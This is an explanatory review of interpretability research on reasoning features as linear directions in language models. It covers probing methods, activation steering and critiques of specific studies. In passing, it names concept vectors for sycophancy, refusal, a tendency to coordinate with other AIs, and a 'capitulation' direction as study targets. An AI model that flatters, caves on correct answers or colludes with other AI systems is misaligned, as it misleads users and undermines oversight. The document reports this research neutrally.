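# Reasoning features as linear directions in language models, and steering decisions with them

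## What does it mean for a reasoning feature to be a direction?

A language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. For each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can often tell from the activations whether the model is working a problem out or recalling a fact, whether the answer it has just written is likely to be right, and whether it is about to go back and revise. Properties like these, which researchers can label and look for in the activations, are called *reasoning features*. Many of them seem to correspond to directions, meaning that the feature gets stronger or weaker as the activation moves along a particular line through the space of possible activations. If so, adding a vector along that line while the model runs should change how the model reasons, and perhaps what it decides. Adding such a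 vector is called *activation steering*.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) has 96 layers. Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer in terms of a *residual stream*, which is one running vector per token. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its result to it.

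A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a small network, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, then processes each token's vector by itself. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the vector after layer $l$ as

$$h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}$$

where $a^{(l)}$ is the contribution of attention and $m^{(l)}$ that of the MLP. At any depth, then, the vector is a plain sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers have added so far. After the last layer the model converts this sum into a score for each token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, and draws the next token from them. The word *activation* usually means the running vector at one layer for one token. It holds hundreds of numbers in a small model and can hold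 tens of thousands in a large one. Since the layers themselves communicate by adding vectors, a researcher who adds one more is using the same channel.

Language models tend to do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps before answering. These steps are called the *chain of thought*, and a *reasoning model*, such as DeepSeek-R1, is trained to write a long one. Each token the model writes becomes part of its input, so a small change early in the chain can alter everything after it.

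In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) sampled thousands of reasoning chains from three open models on mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions. In about 87% of the chains the model proposed only one distinct answer, yet it proposed an answer about eight times on average before stopping. A word like "Wait" or "Hmm" immediately followed at least half of the proposals before the last one. The text alone is therefore a poor guide to whether the model has settled on an answer, which is a good reason to look at the activations.

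### The linear representation hypothesis

The *linear representation hypothesis* holds that a network stores each feature as a fixed direction in activation space, and that the strength of the feature is how far the activation extends along that direction. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, express this as a sum, which for a real model holds only roughly:

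$$h(x) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i(x)\, v_i$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activation for a text $x$, $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $z_i(x)$ is the strength of that feature in the text. The directions are the same for every text, while the strengths vary.

Suppose, for example, that activations had just two numbers and the model represented two features, confidence along $(1, 0)$ and a tendency to backtrack along $(0, 1)$. The activation $(3, 1)$ would then mean confidence 3 and backtracking 1. The confidence is the projection of the activation onto the confidence direction, calculated by multiplying matching entries and adding the results: $3 \times 1 + 1 \times 0 = 3$.

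Feature directions in a real model need not be at right angles. If the backtracking direction is $(-0.6, 0.8)$, it points partly against the confidence direction, and a text with confidence 2 and backtracking 1 has the activation $2(1, 0) + 1(-0.6, 0.8) = (1.4, 0.8)$. The dot product with the confidence direction is 1.4, which is too low because backtracking contributes $-0.6$. The dot product with $(1, 0.75)$ is exactly 2, since that vector is at right angles to the backtracking direction and so backtracking doesn't affect the result. The best vector for reading a feature can therefore differ from the vector the feature adds to the activation.

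Researchers widely suspect that models store more features than their activations have dimensions, in which case the feature directions cannot all be perpendicular. Garg and colleagues worked out how many dimensions are needed to recover the features' strengths. Suppose a model stores $m$ features linearly, of which at most $k$ are active in any one text. If any method of decoding is allowed, a number of dimensions proportional to $k \log(m/k)$ is enough. If the decoding has to be linear, the requirement grows roughly with $k^2$ instead of $k$, so features that are stored linearly may not be readable linearly. Even with linear decoding, the number of features can be exponential in the number of dimensions.

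Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that a reading vector and an added vector are different mathematical objects that look alike because a computer stores both as lists of the same length. The two transform by different rules when the activations are described in new coordinates. The phrase "the confidence direction" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer specifies which vector is meant.

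The usual formal source for the hypothesis is Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They noticed that people had meant three things by it:

- Subspace: the differences between matched pairs, such as "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man", all point the same way.
- Measurement: a *linear probe*, which is a linear classifier trained to predict a label from activations, can read the feature.
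- Intervention: adding a suitable vector changes the feature and leaves unrelated ones alone.

Their main theoretical result is that the reading vector and the added vector coincide if one measures angles so that features which can vary independently are at right angles. They then tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta, and found a common direction for 26 (the exception was the relation between a thing and its parts). In one demonstration, the model's most likely continuation of "Long live the" was "king". Adding more and more of the male-to-female vector made "queen" the most likely and pushed "king" out of the top five words.

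This is good evidence for words and grammar, but weaker evidence for reasoning features, though it is often cited. The theorems concern the vectors at the end of the model, where activations turn into word scores, and Park and colleagues say that they do not address intermediate layers. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out that experiments mostly find the clearest linear structure in those intermediate layers, and that nobody has yet explained why. There is also no obvious pair of words that differ by "about to backtrack" in the way that "king" and "queen" differ by gender.

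Lee and colleagues also separate a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version is false because, for example, several language models represent the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, since a defender can always say that a failed case was not one of the "some". They propose stating the claim for one feature at a time and specifying the model, layer and dataset.

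Activation steering uses the intervention sense. In 2023, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues introduced *activation addition*, which takes the difference between a model's activations on two contrasting prompts and adds it during generation. Later that year, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues averaged such differences over many contrasting examples and named the method contrastive activation addition. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) note in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* that the early steering work assumed that concepts are linear directions.

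### Five kinds of reasoning feature

Reasoning features can be sorted by what their labels describe into five kinds: mode, behaviour, state, consideration and conclusion.

*Mode* is whether the model works an answer out or recalls it. Hong and colleagues averaged activations on reasoning questions, such as "(5+2)*3", and on recall questions, such as the capital of the United States, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. In LLaMA3-8B, questions whose activations lay further along this direction tended to be those that GPT-4o rated as needing more reasoning (rank correlation 0.84). Programming tasks, which call for both reasoning and recall, fell near the boundary between the two groups.

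The labels here belong to the questions, though, and questions can differ in many ways besides the mode they call for. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) used a single direction in a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, to separate mathematics problems from trivia questions with an AUROC of 1.00. (AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.) But a classifier given only the words of the questions reached 0.99, so a "reasoning" direction could largely be a direction for mathematical vocabulary. Hong and colleagues partly address this concern because their direction separates the two groups across question formats and in both English and Chinese.

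A *behaviour* is something the model visibly does in its chain of thought, with backtracking as the standard example. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) reports directions for backtracking, expressing uncertainty and testing examples in models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

*State* is how things stand at a given point in the reasoning, such as how confident the model is or whether it is on the right track. These two can differ, because a model can be confident and wrong. Cheng and colleagues studied confidence by prompting the model for a rating from 0 to 9 after each proposed answer and contrasting the activations behind high and low ratings. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, studied correctness and labelled each intermediate answer by whether it matched the true one.

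A *consideration* is a factor in a decision, such as fairness, risk or a moral framework. The weight a model gives to equal shares when it recommends how to divide a bonus among employees would be a feature of this kind. The closest features in Lee and colleagues' survey are political perspective (liberal or conservative) and gender bias. Researchers have reported linear representations of both.

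A *conclusion* is the answer or action the model leans towards, possibly well before writing it down. Cheng and colleagues review earlier work which found that probes can recover a model's answer, or predict whether it will be right, before the chain of thought ends.

These kinds can overlap. For example, Cheng and colleagues' confidence direction also shifts the probability of backtracking, so this state and this behaviour share some internal structure.

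### Present, decodable, used

Suppose someone reports that a model "represents its confidence as a direction". This could mean any of three things:

- The information is *present*: some decoder, however complicated, can recover the model's confidence from its activations.
- The information is *linearly decodable*: a linear probe can predict it on data that the probe has not seen in training.
- The model *uses* the direction: later computation depends on it, so that changing the activation along it changes the output in the way one would expect.

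Information can be present in a model but hard to decode linearly. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment by Nanda and others on a small transformer that had learned to predict legal moves in Othello. Linear probes identified whether a stone was black or white with only 62–75% accuracy, but identified whether it belonged to the player about to move with 99% accuracy. Colour follows from ownership and whose turn it is, so the information was present, but a linear probe cannot combine the two facts in the way required.

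The difference between a feature being decodable and the model using it is easier to overlook. Suppose a toy model's activation is a pair $(c, s)$, where $c$ is its confidence and $s$ is how much it has written so far, both relative to the average. The model stops reasoning whenever $s$ is positive, regardless of $c$. If confidence happens to grow with the length of the text, typical activations might be $(2, 2)$, $(1, 1)$, $(-1, -1)$ and $(-2, -2)$. On these, a linear probe that reads $c$ recovers the model's confidence exactly and predicts perfectly whether the model will stop. But adding $(5, 0)$ to the activation $(-2, -2)$ gives $(3, -2)$. The probe now reads high confidence, yet the model keeps writing because $s$ is still negative.

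Something similar may happen in real models. Zhang and colleagues trained probes to predict whether an intermediate answer was correct, and every probe scored an AUROC above 0.7 on questions from the dataset it was trained on. The best result was above 0.9, for a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. The probes could be small neural networks, but in many cases a linear one performed as well. Yet the models often kept reasoning after they had reached the right answer. When Zhang and colleagues stopped the reasoning as soon as the probe was confident enough, they saved up to 24% of the tokens without losing accuracy. They conclude that the models encode correctness but "fail to exploit it".

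That is slightly stronger than the evidence allows. The experiment shows that the models stop later than the information would permit, but not that they don't use the information, since the probe only read the activations and nobody edited them. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, make the general point that detecting information in a representation does not explain how the model uses it to produce an output. Explaining that requires intervening on the representation.

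A direction can also exist before a model is trained to reason at length. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) describes a vector computed from the activations of a base model, which has not yet had this training. Adding the vector to the reasoning-trained version of the same model made it backtrack. The vector did more than raise the scores of words like "wait", which suggests that the later training put an existing direction to a new use.

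A large enough push along almost any direction will change a model's output, so an intervention experiment also needs a *control direction*, a random or unrelated vector of similar size, to show that the effect is specific to the direction being tested.

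## How are reasoning features extracted, and how is their linearity measured?

Researchers usually find the direction of a reasoning feature by running a model on many texts, saving the activations at one layer, labelling each activation by whether the feature is present, and computing a vector from the labelled activations. The result depends on both the labels and the formula used to compute the vector, so two researchers studying the same feature in the same model can get quite different vectors.

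### Where the labels come from

Behaviours such as backtracking are visible in the text, so a second model can label them. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff and colleagues had the distilled DeepSeek-R1 models write chains of thought for 500 tasks, and GPT-4o tagged the passages that showed each behaviour. The positive activations for backtracking are those inside a tagged passage, plus the one at the token just before it, where the model moves into the behaviour. Backtracking passages often begin with a word like "Wait", so the resulting direction may partly encode the word. For this reason, they avoided the early layers, where the vectors correlated too strongly with individual tokens.

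To extract features that a prompt can bring about, researchers write contrasting prompts. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (2025), Zhao, Wu and colleagues used positive and negative examples of sycophancy, refusal and four other concepts. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that if the examples come in matched pairs, subtracting one example's activations from the other's cancels whatever the pair shares. Any other consistent difference within the pairs, such as tone or length, stays in the vector.

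Whether a model is on the right track is harder to label, because neither the prompt nor the text reliably shows it. Researchers often go by what the model later answers. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *ChainSearch*, trained a tiny model of 3 million parameters on a number puzzle, in which it combines some of six given numbers to reach a target and can undo moves that lead nowhere. One of their labels marks every token of an attempt by whether the final answer was correct. This is crude, since an attempt that goes wrong, backtracks and then succeeds counts as correct throughout. Their other label is reachability: whether the model can still get to the target from the current numbers without undoing a move. At the attention heads, where directions for the two labels agreed best, their cosine similarity was around 0.5, which is an angle of about 60 degrees. (Cosine similarity is 1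 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

Reachability labels are worth checking, even though reachability sounds exact. In an example with the numbers 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, Nwadike and colleagues present 6 × 75 = 450 as a move that puts the target out of reach. The target can still be reached, because 450 − (3 × 10 − 50 ÷ 10) = 425. This may be a mistake in the illustration and not in the labels themselves.

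Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, labelled activations by their effect on the model's answer. They had LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B reason through questions from 25 tasks and saved the activation at every token of the chain of thought. They then asked the model to answer the same question immediately, and replaced the activation at the last token of this prompt with one from the chain. If the model answered correctly, they labelled the chain activation *recovering*, and otherwise *failed*. On average, 17% of LLaMA's activations and 28% of Qwen's were recovering. The method takes a lot of compute because every token needs a separate run, but the label doesn't depend on how the text reads and can differ between two tokens of the same sentence.

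### Four ways to construct a direction

The simplest construction is the *difference of means*. If $\mu^+$ is the average activation with the feature present and $\mu^-$ the average with it absent, the direction is

$$u = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

Computing a difference of means requires no training or tuning. Venhoff and colleagues had no matched negatives, so they subtracted the average over the whole dataset from $\mu^+$, the average over examples with the feature. If a share $p$ of the data has the feature and $\mu^-$ is the average over the rest, the overall average is $p\mu^+ + (1-p)\mu^-$. Subtracting it from $\mu^+$ leaves $(1-p)(\mu^+ - \mu^-)$, which is shorter than $\mu^+ - \mu^-$ but points in the same direction.

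A *logistic-regression probe* is a linear probe that converts an activation $h$ into a probability that the feature is present:

$$p(h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training chooses the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[y_i \log p(h_i) + (1-y_i)\log(1-p(h_i))\big] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the feature is present in example $i$ and 0 if not. The first term penalises confident mistakes. The second, called *regularisation*, penalises large weights. The direction is $w$.

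The probe's direction depends on the choice of $\lambda$. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that a truth probe's training accuracy stayed between 0.98 and 1.00 across very different regularisation strengths, and argues that one cannot say which features such a probe relies on without fixing the strength arbitrarily. Dropping the penalty can be worse. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) compares linear probes fitted by least squares with and without a penalty. In a testbed based on a hidden Markov model, the unpenalised probe placed over 90% of its weight on a single direction along which the activations hardly varied (a variance of about $10^{-18}$). Changing the activation along such directions had almost no effect on the model. The regularised probe put its weight on directions that did have an effect.

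A *sparse autoencoder* finds directions without labels. It is a small network trained to rebuild each activation from a few entries of a large dictionary. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the standard form, which one can write as

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

The encoder computes a strength $z_j$ for each dictionary entry, and $\sigma$ sets the weak ones to zero. The decoder adds up the directions $d_j$, each scaled by its strength. Training minimises $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$ plus a penalty on the number of nonzero strengths. Researchers usually take $d_j$ as the feature's direction because the decoder's sum has the same form as the one in the linear representation hypothesis. The encoder also has a vector for each entry, which it uses to compute $z_j$ and which may differ from $d_j$.

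The labels come afterwards, when someone works out what each entry stands for. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* that without further assumptions the training objective doesn't determine the true concepts, so an entry may mix several of them and another training run may produce different entries.

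The fourth construction skips the activations' labels and *optimises a vector directly for an output*. The researcher chooses a text $y$ that the model should produce after the prompt $x$, freezes the model, and adjusts the added vector $v$ to make that text as likely as possible:

$$v^* = \arg\min_v \; -\sum_t \log P\big(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x;\; h \leftarrow h + v\big)$$

The arrow means that $h + v$ replaces $h$ while the model runs. For ChainSearch, $y$ was a correct final expression. This is the only one of the four methods that takes the model's later layers into account, but it can produce any vector that raises the probability of the training outputs, even one that has little to do with the feature.

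*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares how well all four methods detect and steer 500 concepts in two Gemma-2 models, with 144 training examples per concept. For steering, a judge model rates the text from 0 to 2 on how well it expresses the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings.

| Construction | Direction | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
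|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | $\mu^+ - \mu^-$ | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Logistic-regression probe | $w$ | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder | $d_j$ (encoder vector for detection) | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Optimised vector | $v^*$ | 0.912 | 0.026 |

All of the steering scores are low, whereas asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894. The concepts are mostly topics, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, so the ranking may not hold for reasoning features.

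The sparse autoencoder's result depends a lot on how one picks the entry. The figures in the table come from entries picked by their existing automatic descriptions. When Wu and colleagues instead used the labelled examples to pick the entry that best detected the concept, AUROC rose to 0.917, though the steering score fell slightly to 0.157. Jørgensen and Hansen matched entries to the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, and kept only those that did well on a separate indicator of steering ability. On the same benchmark, these entries steered almost as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute, but not as well as prompting. The dictionary therefore contained useful directions that the earlier selection had missed.

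### Why two methods can disagree on the same data

In AxBench, the difference of means and the probe detected concepts equally well, but the difference of means was more than twice as good for steering.

Suppose activations have two coordinates. With the feature present they average $(1, 1)$, and with it absent $(-1, -1)$. Within each group the coordinates vary independently around the average, the first with variance 1 and the second with variance 4. The difference of means is

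$$u = (1,1) - (-1,-1) = (2, 2)$$

A classifier should trust the second coordinate less because it is noisier. If the noise is normally distributed, the best linear classifier divides each difference by the variance of that coordinate:

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu^+ - \mu^-) = \left(\tfrac{2}{1}, \tfrac{2}{4}\right) = (2,\, 0.5)$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which in this example just holds the two variances. The angle between the two directions follows from

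$$\cos\theta = \frac{2 \times 2 + 2 \times 0.5}{\sqrt{8}\,\sqrt{4.25}} \approx 0.857$$

so it is about 31 degrees.

The direction $w$ is better for reading the feature. It classifies about 87% of examples correctly with an AUROC of 0.94, against 81% and 0.90 for $u$. But $u$ looks better for changing the feature, because adding $(2, 2)$ to the average activation without the feature gives exactly the average activation with it. Moving along $w$ instead, until the classifier gives the same score as for the average positive example, puts the activation at about $(1.35, -0.41)$. The second coordinate is still on the negative side, so any later layer that depends on it will process the activation as if the feature were absent.

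Here, the measurement and intervention senses of the linear representation hypothesis require different vectors. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) makes the same distinction.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, proved that logistic regression arrives at $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu^+ - \mu^-)$ given unlimited data and equal covariance in both classes. They also compared the logistic regression probe's direction with the difference of means, $\mu^+ - \mu^-$. They computed both directions from sentences about which country a city is in, then added each to LLaMA-2-13B's activations while the model classified false sentences about Spanish vocabulary. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model classified false statements as true as confidently as it did true ones, the probe direction scored 0.13 and the difference of means 0.77. In the 70-billion-parameter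 model, the scores were 0.55 and 0.58, and the probe direction did slightly better when the aim was to make true statements look false.

Zhao and colleagues' results for LLaMA-3.1-8B are more mixed. The difference of means had the higher success rate for three of six concepts, the probe had the higher rate for one, and they tied on two. Each concept had 50 test prompts, so a single prompt changes the success rate by two percentage points. Only the largest gap (38% against 24%, for a tendency to coordinate with other AIs) is large enough to be informative.

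The distance between the directions varies widely. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports cosine similarities between 0.94 and 0.99 in three cases and 0.80 in a fourth, where the two classes overlapped more. It suggests that logistic regression may be preferable when classes overlap. That is a good reason to use it for classification, but not necessarily for steering, as the example above shows. Mehrafarin and Konstas found much lower agreement on their recovering and failed activations. The median cosine between the probe weights and the probe's *activation pattern* was 0.30 in LLaMA and 0.23 in Qwen. The activation pattern is $\Sigma w$, the weights multiplied by the covariance, which undoes the correction for noise. It matched the difference of means almost exactly (0.99). The probe weights also changed more when the researchers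 trained on different subsets of the questions.

The difference of means is not necessarily the "true" direction, because it includes every systematic difference between the two groups. If examples with the feature also tend to be longer, it will include length. It is correct in the toy example because the groups differ systematically only in the feature.

### Grading linearity

Linearity is a matter of degree, and it is usually first measured by the AUROC of a linear probe on held-out examples. For chains of thought, the held-out examples have to come from questions that weren't used in training. Neighbouring tokens have similar activations, so a probe could otherwise score well by matching tokens to a chain it was trained on. Mehrafarin and Konstas held out whole questions and obtained an average AUROC of 0.84 for LLaMA and 0.80 for Qwen, but the scores varied widely. In Qwen, the probe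 scored 0.93 on identifying geometric shapes and 0.52, barely better than guessing, on judging causes.

A linear probe can score low even when the information is present, as the Othello experiment showed. Researchers check for this by training a nonlinear probe on the same activations. If it does much better, the feature is present but not very linear. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, compared linear probes with a nonlinear, kernel-based method for detecting hallucinations in LLaMA-3.1-8B. Using the best single layer, logistic regression, which is linear, got 92.8% of examples right on the main dataset and the nonlinear method got 91.6%, so there was no sign of nonlinearity.

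The results changed when the researchers applied what the probes had learned from question answering to more general hallucinations. The nonlinear method got 82.0% right, linear regression 78.6% and logistic regression 71.0%. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers fitted the probes, since the two linear methods differ by 7.6 points, while linear regression and the nonlinear method differ by only 3.4. Some of it may also come from each classifier's decision threshold, which affects accuracy but not AUROC. The results therefore don't establish that the general feature is nonlinear.

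A nonlinear probe can also be more accurate than a linear one because it is better at memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy and a small neural network 97.3%. They then assigned each word a random part of speech and trained the probes again. The linear probe got 71.2% of these labels right and the neural network 92.8%. The neural network's advantage of 0.1 percentage points on real parts of speech is therefore no evidence of nonlinear structure, since it is so much better at learning arbitrary labels.

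Testing a probe on a different dataset is a stricter test of whether a feature has a single direction. Marks and Tegmark found that in LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated along one direction, while statements of the form "x is smaller than y" separated along the opposite one. Each set looks linear on its own, but a probe trained on one would misclassify the other. In LLaMA-2-70B, both sets separated along the same direction. They suspect that smaller models represent something more superficial, which correlates positively with truth on one dataset and negatively on another. Training probes on statements together with their opposites made them generalise better.

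Mehrafarin and Konstas tested every probe on all the other tasks. The probes did better than chance in 587 of 600 task pairs in both models, but the average AUROC fell to 0.66 in LLaMA and 0.63 in Qwen. Transfer was better between tasks of the same type, and in LLaMA it was worst to and from arithmetic. One plausible interpretation is that the tasks share part of the direction and each adds something of its own.

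Reasoning features also have to hold up over time, since a steering vector usually stays the same while the chain of thought moves on. A probe could have a high AUROC at every position and yet need a different direction each time. Nwadike and colleagues measure this with

$$S = \frac{K\left\lVert \frac{1}{K}\sum_{p=1}^{K} u_p \right\rVert^2 - 1}{K - 1}$$

where $u_p$ is the direction at position $p$, scaled to length 1, and $K$ is the number of positions. The formula looks odd but is simply the average cosine similarity between all pairs of positions. Differences of means were more stable than probe weights, and stability was highest at the attention heads. Decodability rose over the attempt, with an AUROC of about 0.94 for the correctness of the final answer by the end. Even so, none of the directions consistently made the model's answers better. In one of the best results, steering corrected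 5 answers out of 256 and spoiled 4.

### Control labels and simpler explanations

Hewitt and Liang's random labels are a *control task*. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the control labels. Their linear probe had a selectivity of 26.0 percentage points, and their neural network had 4.5. A probe with high accuracy and low selectivity may be accurate because of its own capacity to learn.

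For probes on chains of thought, the most worrying shortcut is position. Early activations might come from recovering chains more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position, which preserves the success rate at each position but removes any other link between activations and labels. In LLaMA, the control probes averaged an AUROC of 0.55, against 0.84 for probes trained on the real labels, so position explains little of the result.

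*Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption that success on a control task's random labels is due only to the probe. If each word always has the same random label, activations that identify the word contain enough information for a probe to learn its label. High control accuracy may therefore reflect how much information the activations contain, as well as how powerful the probe is.

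Comparing a probe with a classifier that doesn't use the model's activations is also useful. In AxBench, a classifier based only on how often each word appears in a text reached an AUROC of 0.914, close to the best method's 0.942. As with Nabi's mathematics and trivia questions, most of what the probe detects could come from the vocabulary.

Researchers also check that a probe beats one trained on shuffled labels by more than chance. This check is necessary, but passing it is weak evidence that the model uses the direction. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) describes removing three such directions from models. The weakest probe scored 0.632, which was statistically significant, and another scored 0.710, but removing either direction changed nothing. Removing a direction whose probe scored 0.778 reduced how often the model changed its answer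 by 4.8 percentage points. Three cases can't establish a threshold, but the first two show that removing a direction can have no effect even when its probe is statistically significant.

### A perfect score for deduction, induction and abduction

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) give a cautionary example of probing for reasoning features in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. They tested whether Qwen3-14B has distinct representations for deduction (applying rules), induction (generalising from observations) and abduction (finding the best explanation). They trained a linear probe on the activation at the last token of the prompt, using 750 tasks split equally among the three types. At layer 32 of 40, the probe identified the reasoning type with 100% accuracy.

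All of the deductive tasks came from one dataset, LogiQA 2.0. All of the inductive ones came from ARC-Challenge, and all of the abductive ones from αNLI. A probe could therefore get a perfect score by recognising the dataset, for example from its subject matter or style. αNLI even gives two answer options where the others give four. (Sahoo and colleagues report that a classifier given only the number of options got 33.3% right. This is puzzling, since labelling every two-option task as abductive and guessing on the rest should give about 67%.)

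They removed the influence of format by predicting each activation from its dataset, number of options and response length, then subtracting the prediction. A probe trained on what remained was right about 33.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They conclude that the separation was entirely due to format.

This doesn't follow, because each type of reasoning came from one dataset, so the dataset's name is the label and regressing it out removes the label too. In the two-coordinate example, this would subtract $(1, 1)$ from every activation with the feature and $(-1, -1)$ from every activation without it. Both groups would then be centred on zero, and a logistic-regression probe could do no better than guess, even though the feature was there and linear by construction. Likewise, if Qwen3-14B had a perfect direction for deduction, this analysis would still have given a result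 near 33%. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the regression may remove genuine signal, and propose that future work regress out only the number of options and the length.

Their steering experiment doesn't have this flaw, but it is very small. They added the difference between the means of two reasoning types while the model attempted at most 15 tasks that it had previously got wrong. It now got 40.0% of them right, compared with an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions of the same size. If they used all 15 tasks, that is a difference of about one task. Five of the random directions did at least as well, which gives

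$$p = \frac{5 + 1}{20 + 1} \approx 0.286$$

The chosen direction was not detectably better than a random one. But with so few tasks, the experiment could have detected only a large effect, and higher accuracy is indirect evidence that the type of reasoning changed.

Sahoo and colleagues also compared the model's written reasoning with descriptions of the three types. The closest description matched the intended type 42.5% of the time. Over several hundred tasks, this is clearly above the 33.3% expected by chance, though they treat it as near chance. It is still weak evidence for distinct types of reasoning, because the wording of the datasets could also produce it.

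The study therefore shows that the design is confounded and that 100% accuracy under it is very weak evidence, but not that the model lacks a direction for deduction. Testing for that direction would require several datasets for each type of reasoning, or tasks of all three types in the same format. Mehrafarin and Konstas avoid the problem because each of their probes uses data from only one task, and almost every question supplies both recovering and failed activations from the same chain.

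## Why are some reasoning features more linear than others?

Lee and colleagues list this as an open problem. Researchers can measure how well a linear probe reads a feature in a given model, layer and dataset, but nobody has a tested theory of why the score is higher for some features than others. There are several candidate explanations, and more than one could be right. They concern how later layers read the activations, how often and how early the feature appeared in training, how many other features are active, the feature's shape, and when the model computes it.

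### How much the scores differ

Few studies appear to score several reasoning features in the same model. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes for three features in each of three models, using the activation at the end of each reasoning step. The features were the stack depth (number of currently open brackets) in a bracket-matching puzzle, whether the final answer to a logic problem is true or false, and which arithmetic operation a step in a word problem uses.

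| Feature | Possible values | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth value | 2 | 91.7% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Stack depth | 11 | 81.1% | 74.9% | 82.0% |
| Arithmetic operation | 3 | 81.8% | 71.2% | 74.2% |

Truth value is the easiest feature to guess, which partly explains why it looks the most linear by far. If all values were equally common, guessing would be right 50% of the time for truth value, 9% for stack depth and 33% for the operation. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1, truth value scores about 0.83, stack depth between 0.72 and 0.80, and the operation between 0.57 and 0.73. The order is the same in all three models, but truth value has only a small lead over stack depth on this scale.

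Even this order is hard to interpret. The model writes the current depth at every step of the bracket puzzle, and it usually writes the equation in a step of a word problem, so a probe for either feature could simply be detecting what the model has just written. The truth value is different because the model doesn't write it until the end of the chain of thought. But three unrelated models scored almost exactly the same on it, which suggests something about the dataset determines the score, such as one answer being much more common than the other.

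A high probe score also doesn't mean that the model is good at the task. Gemma solved none of the bracket puzzles, even though the probe recovered the stack depth with 82% accuracy. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the depth without using it. But guessing among a few kinds of closing bracket should sometimes succeed, so the format of Gemma's answers may partly explain why it solved none.

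Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, used linear probes to predict which ethical considerations a model was drawing on. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B reasoned about moral scenarios in four steps. For each step, another model divided 100 points among five ethical frameworks, such as Kantian deontology and act utilitarianism, according to how much the step drew on each. The probe predicted this division from the activation at the end of the step. At the best layer, its error, measured by KL divergence (0 for a perfect prediction), was 0.123 for Llama and 0.137 for Qwen, compared with 0.159 and 0.165 for a baseline that used only the step number.

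That is a real but modest improvement of roughly a fifth. The labels may partly explain why it is modest, since the leading framework often got only about 35 of the 100 points, which left little for a probe to predict. The baseline also doesn't control for vocabulary, so a probe could easily label a step that mentions "duties" as deontological even if the model had no internal representation of deontology.

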